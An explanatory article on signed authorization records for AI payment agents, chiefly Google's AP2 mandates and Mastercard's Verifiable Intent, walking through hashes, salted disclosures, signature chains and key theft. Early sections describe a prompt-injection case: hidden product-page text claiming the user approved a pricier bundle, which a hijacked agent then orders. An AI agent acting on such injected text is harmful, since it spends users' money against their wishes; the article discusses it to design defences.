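# Cryptographically signed authorization records for AI agents: what they prove and what they cannot prove

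## Why a typed instruction is weak proof of permission

A cryptographically signed authorization record is a machine-readable statement of what a person has allowed an AI agent to do, with a digital signature that other parties can check. An AI agent is software built around a language model that carries out tasks by calling other systems. It searches shops, fills carts, sends messages, edits files and, increasingly, makes payments. When an agent acts for someone, the other party, such as a merchant, bank or database operator, usually has only the agent's claim that the person agreed. Since 2025, payment companies, technology firms and standards groups have published formats meant to replace that claim with evidence. The most developed are the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched, and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard maintains. Both use the term "mandate" for the record.

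A user tells a shopping agent to buy a particular pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in women's size 9 for at most 200 dollars within an hour, then puts the phone away. The agent finds the sneakers at 199 dollars and tries to pay with the user's card. The shoe and the figures come from a worked sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

### What a chat log can show

The merchant receives an order from a program, and the card issuer (the bank that gave the user the card) receives a request to approve 199 dollars. Neither took part in the conversation. Suppose both want proof that the user allowed this purchase, and the only evidence is what the user typed.

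A typed instruction is often ambiguous. "Those gold sneakers, up to $200, in the next hour" refers to something earlier in the chat. It is unclear whether the $200 includes shipping and tax, and a sales tax of just over half a percent would push a $199 pair past the cap. It is also unclear whether the agent must place the order within the hour or the shop must also confirm it by then. A shop assistant would ask the user, but a merchant's server can only compare the sentence with the cart by giving both to another language model, which would also be guessing what the user meant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, makes the general point that a typed request expresses a goal but does not specify, in a form a program can check, which operations, objects, recipients and times the user permits. The agent's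 model infers these, and outsiders have nothing to check the inference against.

The agent provider, the company that supplies and runs the agent, keeps the log. A merchant who asks for it cannot tell whether the text the provider hands over is complete and unaltered. If the purchase went wrong because the agent malfunctioned, the provider also has the most to lose from an accurate log. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (the industry association behind passkeys), says an advantage of Verifiable Intent is that merchants and issuers can check a purchase without relying on "proprietary logs or opaque systems". Attaching the whole chat to every order would be a poor fix because the conversation may reveal who the sneakers are for, or what else the user can afford. AP2 lists the content of users' prompts among the things a payment protocol should protect.

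Even a complete, authentic and clear log would not show why the agent acted as it did. Language models take in the user's instructions and the content of web pages as one stream of text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. For example, a product page might contain a line, invisible to human shoppers, stating that the customer has already approved the collector's bundle at 390 dollars. If the agent acts on that line, the merchant receives an order that looks like any other. The 200-dollar cap is still in the log, but neither the merchant nor the issuer can see that log.

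AP2 is designed on the assumption that prompt injection cannot feasibly be prevented in the present state of agent security, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Surapani and colleagues classify injection as a way around authorization, in which an outsider uses text to exploit the authority that the user gave to the agent. That classification seems right here, because the injected agent already has everything it needs to pay, without a stolen password. Even without an attacker, a model can misread the request or invent a product detail, and the resulting order looks equally ordinary.

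Older payment systems avoided much of this because a person made the purchase. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), Mastercard's announcement of Verifiable Intent, describes the tap of a card or the click on "buy" as a visible sign that every party understood. The click normally came from a person looking at the item and the price, though it was never strong evidence, since a thief with a card number can click too. When an agent completes the order, there may be no person looking at either.

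### Why access is not permission

Besides typing an instruction, the user could give the agent the password to their account at the shop. A successful login then shows that whoever is logging in knows the password, but that proof is the same whether the cart holds $199 sneakers or a $1,900 television.

An API key has the same weakness. It is a long secret string that one program sends to another with each request, and anyone who has it can use it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one, or a call the user wanted from one that an injected instruction triggered.

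OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an application to read your calendar, is a better candidate. When you approve, the service issues the application a token, a piece of data that grants limited access without revealing your password. These limits, called scopes, are usually broad. A scope such as "send email" does not restrict the recipients, the subject or how often the application can send. A scope for payments would let the agent pay without limiting it to these sneakers, this price or one pair.

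OAuth need not be this coarse. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry structured details of a single transaction, presumably including a payee and an amount. Surapani and colleagues therefore think the unsolved problem is how to link a request in ordinary language, the agent's chain of decisions and the final action in a way that a system can enforce. They do not blame the token format. The *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025) traces the difficulty to OAuth's older assumption that the application asking for access faithfully represents what its user wants. (The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal rather than a standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.) That assumption is fair for a calendar program, whose code does the same thing every day, but an agent decides its steps as it goes.

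Security engineers separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which establishes whether that party may do what it requests. Passwords and keys mostly serve authentication. AP2 lists three questions that agent payments leave open. Authorization is the question of how anyone can verify that the user gave the agent authority for a particular purchase. Authenticity is the question of whether the agent's request reflects what the user really wanted, without errors or invented details. Accountability is the question of who is responsible for a fraudulent or mistaken purchase, whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the issuer or another firm that processes the payment. For the sneakers, the questions are whether the user allowed a purchase at 199 dollars, whether these are the sneakers they had in mind, and who loses money if they are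 not.

A signed record bears most directly on authorization. How far it reaches into the other two depends on what a signature is.

### Hashes, salts, keys and signatures

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, the default in AP2, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share a hash. A record that contains the hash of the merchant's checkout page for the sneakers at 199 dollars therefore identifies that checkout, and a checkout at 390 dollars will not match.

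A hash can also hide a value, but only if the value is hard to guess. If a record shows only the hash of the user's spending cap, and the cap is a whole number of cents up to 200 dollars, there are 20,000 possible amounts. A merchant can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the record's maker can join a random string, called a salt, to the value before hashing it. With a salt of 128 random bits, the merchant would have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts to try for each amount. To reveal the cap later, the record's holder gives the other party the amount and its salt, and the other party recomputes the hash. AP2 requires salts to block this kind of guessing.

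A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Computing the public key from the private one is quick; going the other way is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible with today's computers. Write *m* for the bytes of the record, H for the hash function, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public key. Signing and checking then look like this:

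- signature = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, signature) = accept or reject

Only someone who can use *sk* can produce a signature that passes the check for *m* under *pk*. Checking requires no secret, which is an improvement over passwords, because a merchant who verifies the user's signature learns nothing that would let the merchant sign as the user.

A valid signature shows only that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not identify the signer or show that the signer rightfully owns the key. Malicious software on a phone, for example, may be able to trigger the chip that signs without ever seeing the key. The signature also does not establish when the signing took place, since the signer supplies any date inside the record. A signed record can be copied like any other file, and every copy passes the check as well as the original.

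The signature check fails if someone changes a signed payment cap from 20000 to 39000, but it does not establish what 20000 means. AP2 defines the cap as a whole number of cents, so 20000 means $200. However, the example printed right below that definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A program that followed the example would read 20000 as $20,000, and the signature would be valid under either reading.

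### Seven claims between a signature and a bound user

To hold the user to the purchase, a merchant needs more than a valid signature. Seven separate claims must be true, and cryptography alone establishes only the first.

1. The key signed these bytes. Given the right public key and a signature scheme that nobody has broken, the check settles this.

2. The named user controlled the key. In the sneaker sample the signing key bears the label "agent-provider-key-1". The agent provider signed, in other words, and the merchant relies on that company for the claim that the user had any part in it. AP2 also allows a signature made with a credential that the user holds, for instance in a digital wallet, in which case the merchant relies on whoever issued the credential. Phones also get stolen, and relatives learn passcodes.

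3. The user was shown what the bytes say. People read screens and keys sign bytes, with software in between. AP2 assigns this job to a "trusted surface", a screen and its code with no language model in them, so that an injected agent cannot display one purchase and obtain a signature on another. The claim is then as good as that code.

4. The user understood and agreed. A fingerprint on a sensor shows that a finger was there. It does not show that its owner read the line about the return policy.

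5. The limits express what the user wanted. The record may permit one pair of a listed product, from a listed merchant, for up to 200 dollars, while the user wanted a present that would arrive by Friday and never thought to mention it. Some wishes also make it into the record without becoming limits. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) treats amount, payee and merchant as conditions that a machine enforces, and product name, brand, colour and size as descriptive information. "Gold" and "women's 9" can therefore stand in a signed record without any program testing them. The difference between what the user wanted and what the record states is the intent gap.

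6. The purchase fell within limits that were still in force and unused. That 199 is less than 200 is easy to check. "Unused" is harder, because the signature on a record for one pair remains valid after the agent has bought one pair. Somebody has to keep count. AP2 forbids the agent to present a further purchase under the same record until it has received a signed rejection of the previous one, and it lets the payment firms refuse overlapping attempts.

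7. The law holds the user to it. This depends on the rules of card networks and the law of the place, and the specifications do not try to settle it. AP2 leaves the details of dispute resolution outside its scope, and Mastercard excludes both dispute resolution and regulatory compliance from Verifiable Intent.

No claim on this list follows from the ones before it. A thief with an unlocked phone can produce a valid signature. An honest owner can sign a record that a faulty screen misdescribed, or read an accurate screen carefully and still approve limits that leave out what mattered most to them. However, the law can bind a buyer on much less than the full list. People incur debts every day by clicking buttons, with no signature of their own. A merchant therefore needs to show everything on the list only if its case rests on the signed record. The merchant can also use other evidence, such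 as delivery records and past purchases.

Promoters of these systems sometimes conflate the claims. AP2 promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent", where non-repudiable means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. But no signature can prove intent, which is the subject of the fifth claim. Mastercard's summary of Verifiable Intent similarly conflates the user's wishes with the scope the user delegated. The problem it describes is that nobody in the transaction can verify that the agent's actions reflect what the user wanted, but the solution it offers is cryptographic evidence that the actions stayed within scope. The technology can support only the claim about scope, and only if the right person approved the record.

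Unlike a chat log on the provider's server, the signed sneaker record can still limit what the agent buys. If the merchant and the payment firms check the record properly, an agent compromised by prompt injection cannot get the 390-dollar bundle through. It might buy something the user will regret, but only the listed shoe from the listed merchant, for no more than 200 dollars. AP2 makes this more modest case in its discussion of security, with the stated aim of limiting the worst outcome when the model chooses badly.

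### How the proposals developed

Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. Weiss (2025) reported in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins* that the partners included the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the software company Salesforce. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI* (2025) reported that more than 60 merchants and financial institutions backed the launch. Their backing shows interest in the protocol but doesn't measure its use. AP2's public code samples still run against mock payment providers, so developers can try the protocol without moving money.

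Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, on 5 March 2026 and published a draft specification with working code. Fourez promised to build it into Mastercard's agent payment service in the following months. Verifiable Intent overlaps with AP2. Kaushik describes AP2 as the layer in which the parties to a payment coordinate around what the user authorized, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that supplies the evidence, which can be used with or without AP2.

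AP2 and Verifiable Intent then moved to a standards body, the FIDO Alliance, which announced the work on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The alliance set up a new working group on how users delegate actions to agents, and asked its existing payments group to develop specifications for purchases by agents, starting from both standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced the release of AP2 version 0.2, which introduced "Human Not Present" payments. In these payments, which include the sneaker purchase, the user sets the limits and leaves, and the agent completes the order alone.

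Work outside payments began at about the same time. The paper *Agentic JWT* (September 2025) proposed extending OAuth so that each agent action refers back to a user's intent, registered with the server that issues the tokens, and to a step in a workflow that the server has approved. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for small pieces of signed data.) The paper's prototype blocked every threat request in its own test, and its integrity checks added less than two milliseconds. This is encouraging, but a prototype's performance on its own test is little evidence of how it would perform against attackers who have studied the design. The proposal became an Internet-Draft in December 2025, and a further version, the IETF's *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2026), followed in June. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Agent Trust Profile* takes a narrower approach and issues a short-lived signed token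 for each action, containing only what the receiving system needs to see, with evidence of human approval for high-risk operations.

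## What the record contains and how its parts are tied together

AP2 version 0.2 calls for seven signed documents in the purchase of one pair of sneakers. Two open mandates hold the user's limits. The merchant signs a checkout, which lists the item and the price. Two closed mandates apply the user's limits to that checkout, and two receipts record whether the merchant and its payment processor accepted them.

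The mandates come in pairs because different companies check them. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The payment mandate, which covers what the agent may pay, goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider (the firm that releases the card details, such as a digital wallet).

### The limits the user approves

The open checkout mandate in AP2's sneaker sample has these parts:

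- `vct` gives the type and version of the document, here `mandate.checkout.open.1`.
- `constraints` holds the limits: one pair of the gold sneaker in women's size 9, identified by its product code, from one shop, Demo Merchant.
- `cnf`, short for confirmation, holds the agent's public key.
- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry. They lie 3,600 seconds apart, which gives the agent its hour.

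Putting the agent's public key in the record is called key binding. Someone who copies the open mandate cannot buy anything with it, because a closed mandate is valid only if it is signed with the matching private key.

The 200-dollar cap is in a separate document, the open payment mandate, which allows any amount from 0 to 20000 cents, lists Demo Merchant as the only payee and includes a hash of the open checkout mandate. The agent's key and the two times are the same as before. The merchant's half of the record therefore has no price limit, which matters when the price changes.

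### From a cart to a receipt

Once the agent has filled a cart, the merchant returns the checkout as a signed token, `checkout_jwt`. AP2 leaves the contents of this token to the shopping protocol the two sides use, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which standardises how agents and shops exchange carts and orders. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the merchant to sign every checkout response and the agent's side to verify that signature before showing the checkout to the user.

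The agent then signs the closed checkout mandate, which contains the merchant's signed checkout and a hash of it, `checkout_hash`. The mandate also has a field for the intended recipient and a one-time number, which both help a verifier detect replay. The closed payment mandate contains the payee, the amount (19900 cents), the card (ending in 4242) and the same hash under another name, `transaction_id`. According to the sample's timestamps, the agent signed the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the user's approval and the closed checkout mandate 6 seconds later.

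If the user stays to approve the final price, the closed mandates record that approval directly and the agent needs no open mandates, which reduces the set to five documents.

The merchant responds to the closed checkout mandate with a checkout receipt. The receipt records success or error, the issuer and the time, and on success it can include an order number. The payment processor's receipt has a payment number and can include confirmation numbers from the processor and the network. Both must send a receipt even when they refuse. Every receipt includes the hash of the closed mandate it was issued for, so the agent cannot present a refusal of one purchase as a refusal of another.

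The AP2 draft still has inconsistencies in its formats. It requires programs to match the document type exactly, including the version number at the end, but its table of fields gives the type of a closed checkout mandate as `mandate.checkout`, without the number. A program written from the table would reject every mandate that correctly included the number. The outcome field is also named `result` in AP2's general description of receipts but `status` in the checkout and payment receipts.

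### How the hashes join the documents

With H again standing for the hash function, the seven documents contain these links:

| Field | Document that contains it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `conditional_transaction_id` | open payment mandate | H(open checkout mandate) |
| `sd_hash` | closed checkout mandate | H(open checkout mandate) |
| `sd_hash` | closed payment mandate | H(open payment mandate) |
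| `checkout_hash` | closed checkout mandate | H(signed checkout) |
| `transaction_id` | closed payment mandate | H(signed checkout) |
| `reference` | checkout receipt | H(closed checkout mandate) |
| `reference` | payment receipt | H(closed payment mandate) |

Since `checkout_hash` and `transaction_id` are hashes of the same text, they must be equal. A thief who steals the payment mandate for the sneakers cannot use it to buy a television, because the television's checkout has a different hash.

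The links also show the order in which the documents were created, since nobody can hash a document that does not exist yet. This helps expose an agent provider that falsifies a record later. Suppose the user complains and the provider produces a new open mandate with a cap of 400 dollars, backdated to before the purchase. The date alone would not reveal the forgery. However, the payment processor's receipt contains the hash of the closed payment mandate, which contains the hash of the original open mandate. The new mandate does not match that hash, and the provider cannot change a receipt that the processor has already signed and sent to others.

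*Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026), an Internet-Draft that extends an existing standard for signed credentials, defines the format that chains an open mandate to a closed one. Under the existing standard, the holder of a credential signs a short statement to prove that it has the right key. The draft lets that statement carry content of its own, so the statement an agent signs to prove that it holds the key named in the open mandate is also the closed mandate.

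Oliver insists that verifiers check this chain in both directions. The key in the open mandate must verify the signature on the closed one, and the hash in the closed mandate must match the open one. Checking only the key is not enough if the agent uses one key for several tasks. If the user had also approved the purchase of a camera for up to 900 dollars under the same agent key, the agent's signature on a closed mandate would verify against the key in either open mandate, and a malicious agent could pair the closed mandate with either one. The hash prevents this by tying each closed mandate to one open mandate.

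AP2 relies on this draft for its chain, although the draft is a first version by a single author at Google. The draft expires on 23 October 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

Hashing also makes the record sensitive to how it is stored. If a program saves the checkout and later writes it out with an extra space or reordered fields, the content is the same but the hash changes and the link breaks. AP2 tells parties to a dispute to keep the mandates in their original encoded form. For the merchant's signature, UCP instead has a program rewrite the checkout in a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and field order, before signing it or checking the signature. UCP's stated reason is that mandates pass through several companies' systems and someone may need to verify them months later.

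In AP2's sample, the readable text and the signed bytes differ. The readable version of the sneaker checkout gives the price as 199.0 and lists 30-day returns. The encoded version below it, which carries the merchant's signature, gives the price as 19900 and contains no return policy, only links to a privacy policy and terms of service. This is presumably a documentation error, but in a real purchase with the same mismatch, the merchant would not have signed the return policy the user read.

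### Changing 199 dollars to 299

Suppose the price becomes 299 dollars somewhere along the way. The check that fails depends on who changes it, and where.

If someone edits the checkout after the merchant has signed it, the merchant's signature no longer verifies, and the checkout's hash no longer matches `checkout_hash` or `transaction_id`. If someone edits the amount in the closed payment mandate, the altered text no longer matches the hash that the agent signed. In either case, the forger needs a private key to make the altered record verify.

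A change made by the parties that hold the keys is harder to catch. The merchant raises the price and signs a new checkout at 299 dollars, and an agent misled by an injected instruction signs two new closed mandates for it. Every signature is valid and every hash matches. Only the cap check fails. The price exceeds the 200-dollar cap, so the credential provider must refuse to release the card details.

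The merchant's check of the same purchase would succeed, because the checkout contains the right shoe, from the right shop, in the right quantity, and the merchant's half of the record has no cap to compare with the price. In AP2's sample flow, the agent must obtain a payment token from the credential provider before it can complete the checkout, so the refusal comes before the purchase goes through. Still, the user's 200-dollar limit depends on the payment firms checking it properly.

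The amounts in the two halves can also differ. The agent could present a checkout for 299 dollars with a payment mandate for 199 dollars that contains the correct hash of that checkout. The hashes match and the payment is under the cap. AP2's verification rules don't explicitly require anyone to compare the payment amount with the checkout total. The nearest rule requires the payment processor to verify that the payment credential is "appropriately scoped to the Checkout", which a careful processor would take to include the amount. The merchant would probably ask for 299 dollars and the payment would fail. But matching hashes show only that both mandates refer to the same checkout, so someone still has to compare the amounts.

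### Showing one field and hiding the rest

A signature covers a whole document, so removing a line normally invalidates the signature. The agent would then have to show every verifier everything the user approved. AP2 avoids this by using a format called SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure JWT). *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), a specification the Internet Engineering Task Force published in November 2025, defines the format.

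The method uses the salted hashes described earlier. For each field that the holder may later want to hide, the issuer (whoever creates and signs the record) chooses a random salt and makes a small package, known as a disclosure:

- disclosure = (salt, field name, value)
- digest = H(disclosure)

The issuer puts the digest into the document in place of the field, signs the document, and gives it to the holder along with all the disclosures. The holder passes on the signed document with whichever disclosures it chooses. The verifier hashes each disclosure it receives and looks for the result among the signed digests. If it finds a match, the issuer must have signed that value. The salts keep the verifier from guessing the undisclosed values from their digests.

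*SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026) gives the example of an identity credential with nine such fields. Its holder, John Doe, proves his address and that he is over 65, but withholds the other seven fields, including his name and date of birth.

Terbu and colleagues forbid hiding certain fields, such as the expiry time and the holder's key. A holder who could hide the expiry time could make an expired credential look like one that never expires. AP2's sneaker sample puts these fields inside a disclosure, but that disclosure contains the whole mandate. The agent therefore cannot remove the expiry time alone, and it gains nothing by withholding all of it. The provider's signature on this sample directly covers little more than one digest, and it covers the rest of the mandate only through that digest.

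If the user had allowed three shops, the agent would show Demo Merchant only its own entry, so the shop would not learn which competitors the user considered. AP2 counts only the entries that the agent reveals, so hiding a shop can never add a permission. With a list of forbidden shops, the agent could escape a restriction by hiding the entry that applied. Demo Merchant could still see the digests of the two hidden entries and conclude that the user had alternatives, so the trusted surface may add decoy digests that correspond to no entry.

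This kind of hiding seems to conflict with one of the links in the table. In the sneaker sample, the open payment mandate contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, which is identical to the `sd_hash` in the closed checkout mandate. An `sd_hash` covers both the signed document and the disclosures the agent sends. If the agent withholds two shops, its `sd_hash` changes, but the hash in the open payment mandate was fixed when the user approved it. A processor that compared the two would reject an honest purchase. The problem does not appear in the sample because the agent withholds nothing. Oliver offers an alternative hash that covers only the signed document, which would solve the problem, but AP2 does not specify which parts its own link should cover.

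Splitting the record into checkout and payment mandates keeps more information private than withholding any single disclosure does. The merchant needs to know which shoes to send but not the user's spending limit, because a shop that knew the user would pay 200 dollars would have little reason to charge 180. The card network needs to know the amount, the payee and the card, but not that the purchase was women's sneakers. If there is a dispute, someone can match the two mandates because both contain the hash of the same checkout.

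The merchant may still be able to read both halves. UCP places the payment mandate inside the payment token, which the agent sends to the merchant and the merchant forwards to its processor. The merchant can read the cap in the token unless the credential provider encrypts the token or replaces its contents with a reference. AP2 also allows one company to act as both merchant and payment processor, and such a company sees both halves anyway.

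### Can the network guess the cart?

The card network receives the checkout's hash, as `transaction_id`, but not the checkout itself. Unlike the digests in an SD-JWT, this hash has no salt of its own. The network also knows the shop and the price. If the shop sells forty products at 199 dollars, the network could hash the forty possible checkouts and see which one matches.

AP2's defence is that the hash covers the merchant's signature along with the list of items:

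- `transaction_id` = H(checkout contents, merchant's signature)

To test a guess, the network would need the signature as well as the contents. AP2's main specification requires the merchant to use a scheme such as ECDSA, which normally produces a different signature each time it signs the same text. It forbids deterministic schemes such as Ed25519, which always produce the same signature for the same text.

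An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*. The signer picks a secret random number *k*, called a nonce. With *G* a fixed point on an elliptic curve, *n* the number of points that *G* generates, *m* the message and *sk* the private key:

- *r* = the x-coordinate of *kG*, modulo *n*
- *s* = *k*⁻¹(H(*m*) + *r* · *sk*), modulo *n*

A new *k* gives a new *r* and a new *s*, so two checkouts for the same sneakers at the same price have different signatures and therefore different hashes.

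The danger in a deterministic scheme is narrower than AP2's wording suggests. The network does not have the merchant's private key, so it cannot compute even a deterministic signature itself and would have to get one from the merchant. Someone at the network could put the same sneakers in a cart at the merchant's shop and receive a signed checkout. If the contents were identical to the user's and the scheme were deterministic, the signatures and hashes would match, and the network would know what the user bought. A randomised signature prevents this because the merchant's second signature differs from the first.

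ECDSA can also be deterministic. Many software libraries compute *k* from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random, because a faulty random number generator can produce the same *k* for two different messages. Anyone who sees both signatures can then subtract one equation from the other, solve for *k* and recover the private key. Computing *k* from the message removes that risk, but the same cart then always gets the same signature. A merchant with such a library follows AP2's rule to use ECDSA but loses the protection the rule was meant to give. The verifier cannot tell from a single signature how *k* was chosen, and the algorithm label in the token, ES256, is the same in both cases.

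Conversely, a developer reported on GitHub that Apple's implementation of Ed25519 does not produce deterministic signatures. The algorithm's name alone therefore does not reliably indicate whether the hash is safe.

AP2's security chapter has a better rule, which allows a deterministic scheme as long as the checkout contains a salt that is random enough. UCP calls version 0.2 "internally inconsistent" on this point and notes that AP2's maintainers are considering a move to the security chapter's rule. UCP adds that its checkouts already differ from one another because each has a unique identifier.

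An identifier that is unique but predictable, such as a serial number, would be enough to prevent the attack just described. The network might guess that the user's checkout was number 1,001, but the merchant will not sign a new cart under that number, and nobody else can. A serial number would not give this protection if an implementation hashed the checkout without its signature. A long random identifier works in both cases and adds no work for the merchant, so it is the safer choice whichever algorithm the merchant uses.

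### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) also uses SD-JWT and divides a purchase into checkout and payment, but it arranges the record in layers. Each layer after the first must be signed with the private key that matches the public key in the layer before it.

| Layer | From and to | Main contents | Signing key | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | credential provider to user | email address, last four digits of the card, key of the user's device | credential provider's | about a year |
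| 2, user confirms final values | user to agent and verifier | final checkout and payment | user's device | about 15 minutes |
| 2, agent decides | user to agent and verifier | limits on checkout and payment, agent's key | user's device | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, only if the agent decides | agent to merchant and network | final checkout for the merchant, final payment for the network | agent's | about 5 minutes |

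In Mastercard's example of a purchase that the user confirms, the user orders three tennis balls at $5.99. Layer 2 contains the final price because the user has seen it, and the agent only passes the record on. The record contains no agent key because the agent has nothing to decide, and 15 minutes is enough time to deliver the record.

When the user asks instead for a racket and some balls for under $300 from one shop, layer 2 corresponds to AP2's open mandates and layer 3 to the closed ones. Layer 3 has two parts, and the `transaction_id` in the network's part must equal the `checkout_hash` in the merchant's part, as in AP2. Mastercard also requires the checkout and payment limits in layer 2 to contain the same agent key, so that one agent cannot choose the goods while another pays.

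Layer 1 connects the user's device to a card account before any shopping begins, so a verifier can follow the signatures from the agent back to the firm that supplied the card. AP2 supports a similar arrangement as an option, but its sneaker sample has no such layer and starts from the agent provider's key.

The lifetimes generally get shorter as the record becomes more specific. A thief who copies a layer 3 record has about five minutes to use it. But that limit does little against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent can keep signing new layer 3 records while layer 2 is valid, which can be a month. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The sneaker user's one-hour expiry would follow that advice, but Mastercard's range starts at 24 hours.

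### Valid records with false contents

If all the signatures verify and all the hashes match, the checks show that nobody has changed the documents since they were signed. They also show which documents belong together and which key signed each one, but not whether anything in the documents is true.

Suppose Demo Merchant signs a checkout for "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" but ships a counterfeit. The record would still pass every check. The signed checkout is useful evidence of what the merchant promised, but its hashes can't verify the shoes themselves.

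AP2 compares the product code in the user's limits with the code in the checkout and ignores the title beside it, but the merchant decides what each code means. If the merchant reuses the sneaker's code for a size 8 between the user's approval and the purchase, the purchase still meets the limit, even though the user approved a different size.

The same is true of a record's stated type. A credential can list additional types it belongs to, but Terbu and colleagues warn that this list is "only as trustworthy as the Issuer itself". Likewise, the label `mandate.checkout.open.1` means that the signer presents the document as an approval of limits, but it is not evidence that anyone approved them.

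The clearest gap in the sneaker record is that it doesn't identify the user. None of the four mandates in AP2's sample contains the user's name, account or public key. The closest they come is the card ending in 4242, which identifies a means of payment. The open mandates are supposed to carry the user's permission, but their only public key is the agent's and their only signature is the agent provider's.

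## Whose key signs, and what happens when a key is stolen or lost

AP2 offers two ways to connect a mandate to a person. In its User Credential model, the user's wallet signs the mandate with a key that an issuer, such as a bank, has vouched for. In its Trusted Agent Provider model, the agent provider signs the mandate, as in the sneaker sample. The choice determines whom a merchant relies on and which keys attackers have the most reason to steal.

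### The wallet's key or the provider's key

In the user-credential model, the issuer gives the wallet a digital credential before any shopping starts. The credential contains the public half of a key pair, and the wallet keeps the private half. AP2's sample for this model is the purchase of a Holland Lop rabbit for 150 dollars. Once the user approves, the wallet signs the checkout and payment mandates, and a verifier follows the chain:

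1. It checks the issuer's signature on the credential with a public key it already trusts.
2. It reads the user's public key from the credential.
3. It uses that key to check the wallet's signature on the mandates.

The credential in the rabbit sample reveals the last four digits of a card, a code for the card network and an identifier, but no name. The chain therefore leads to whoever received a credential for that card. The merchant relies on the issuer to have checked who that was, and to give credentials only to wallets that ask the user before they sign. If a wallet signs whatever an agent sends it, its signature is weak evidence that the user agreed, even if the key is secure.

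In the provider model, the agent provider shows the mandate on its own screen, and the user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The provider then signs with its own key. AP2's description labels this key `user_sk`, with a note that it is the provider's key in this model. The name is misleading because a "user-signed" mandate here is the provider's statement that the user agreed. That statement may well be true, but the provider could produce the same bytes with no user present. If the user later denies the purchase, there is no signature from the user's own key to disprove the denial, so AP2's promise of non-repudiable proof from the user makes little sense in this model.

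The user-credential model suits merchants because one credential works with any number of agents. A shop that trusts the user's bank can take an order from an agent it doesn't know. Verifiable Intent uses this model throughout, with the user's device key signing every layer 2 record. Mastercard wants the format to work across devices, wallets and other payment networks, which is easier if the key belongs to the user and not to one company's agent. Kaushik argues more generally for a shared trust layer, because incompatible AI payment schemes would each need their own security and integration work.

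However, somebody must first issue millions of people credentials that their wallets can use to sign mandates. The provider model doesn't need this step, so a company with an app and logged-in users can start as soon as merchants trust it, and the user sees only a confirmation screen. But every verifier has to decide which agent providers to trust. A large shop might manage this for five providers, but a small shop dealing with fifty will probably leave the decision to its payment processor, which AP2 permits.

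AP2 refers to a "trust list of Agent Providers" but does not define who maintains it, how a provider gets onto it or how quickly a compromised provider comes off. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told the US standards agency NIST that many risks in agent identity are failures of trust governance, such as improvised lists of approved parties, keys that staff register by hand and weak ways to revoke them. Better token formats or encryption would not fix these. The user-credential model has the same problem, since a merchant still needs to know which issuers to trust.

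AP2 also allows an agent provider to issue user credentials. The chain then has an extra signature, but the same company vouches for the user and supplies the agent. One company may even run the agent, the approval screen and the store of card details. A merchant who counts signatures could overestimate how many independent parties have checked the purchase. The provider's credential is probably enough for a 12-dollar lunch, but a merchant selling a 5,000-dollar watch has good reason to ask for one from another issuer.

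### What a thief could do with each key

AP2 mostly leaves open where companies keep their keys, so the second column below gives the likely place.

| Key | Likely place | What a thief could sign | How long it would work | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's | issuer's servers, in special hardware | credentials that tie users' cards to the thief's own keys | until verifiers stop trusting the key | cardholders, or the issuer if it compares credentials in use with those it issued |
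| User device's | secure chip in the phone | any mandate for that user's card | until the credential expires or the issuer revokes it | the user |
| Agent provider's | provider's servers | mandates in the name of any of its users | until verifiers remove the key from their lists | users, then the provider |
| Agent's | agent's server or a signing service | purchases within open mandates that name the key | until those mandates expire | the user, from a notification or card statement |
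| Merchant's | shop's servers or its sales platform | false checkouts and receipts in the shop's name | until verifiers stop trusting the key | the merchant, when a document matches no order |

A thief who steals the agent's key in the sneaker sample can buy only one pair of sneakers from one shop within the hour. The provider's key is far more valuable because it lets a thief replace the user's limits. The thief creates a new agent key, names it in a new open mandate with a cap of 5,000 dollars, and signs the mandate as the provider. Every signature, hash and cap check then passes. The thief still has to persuade a credential provider to release somebody's card details, and a careful credential provider may ask for more than a mandate. AP2 refers readers to its security chapter for the risks of the provider's key, but that chapter does not list theft of the key among its threats.

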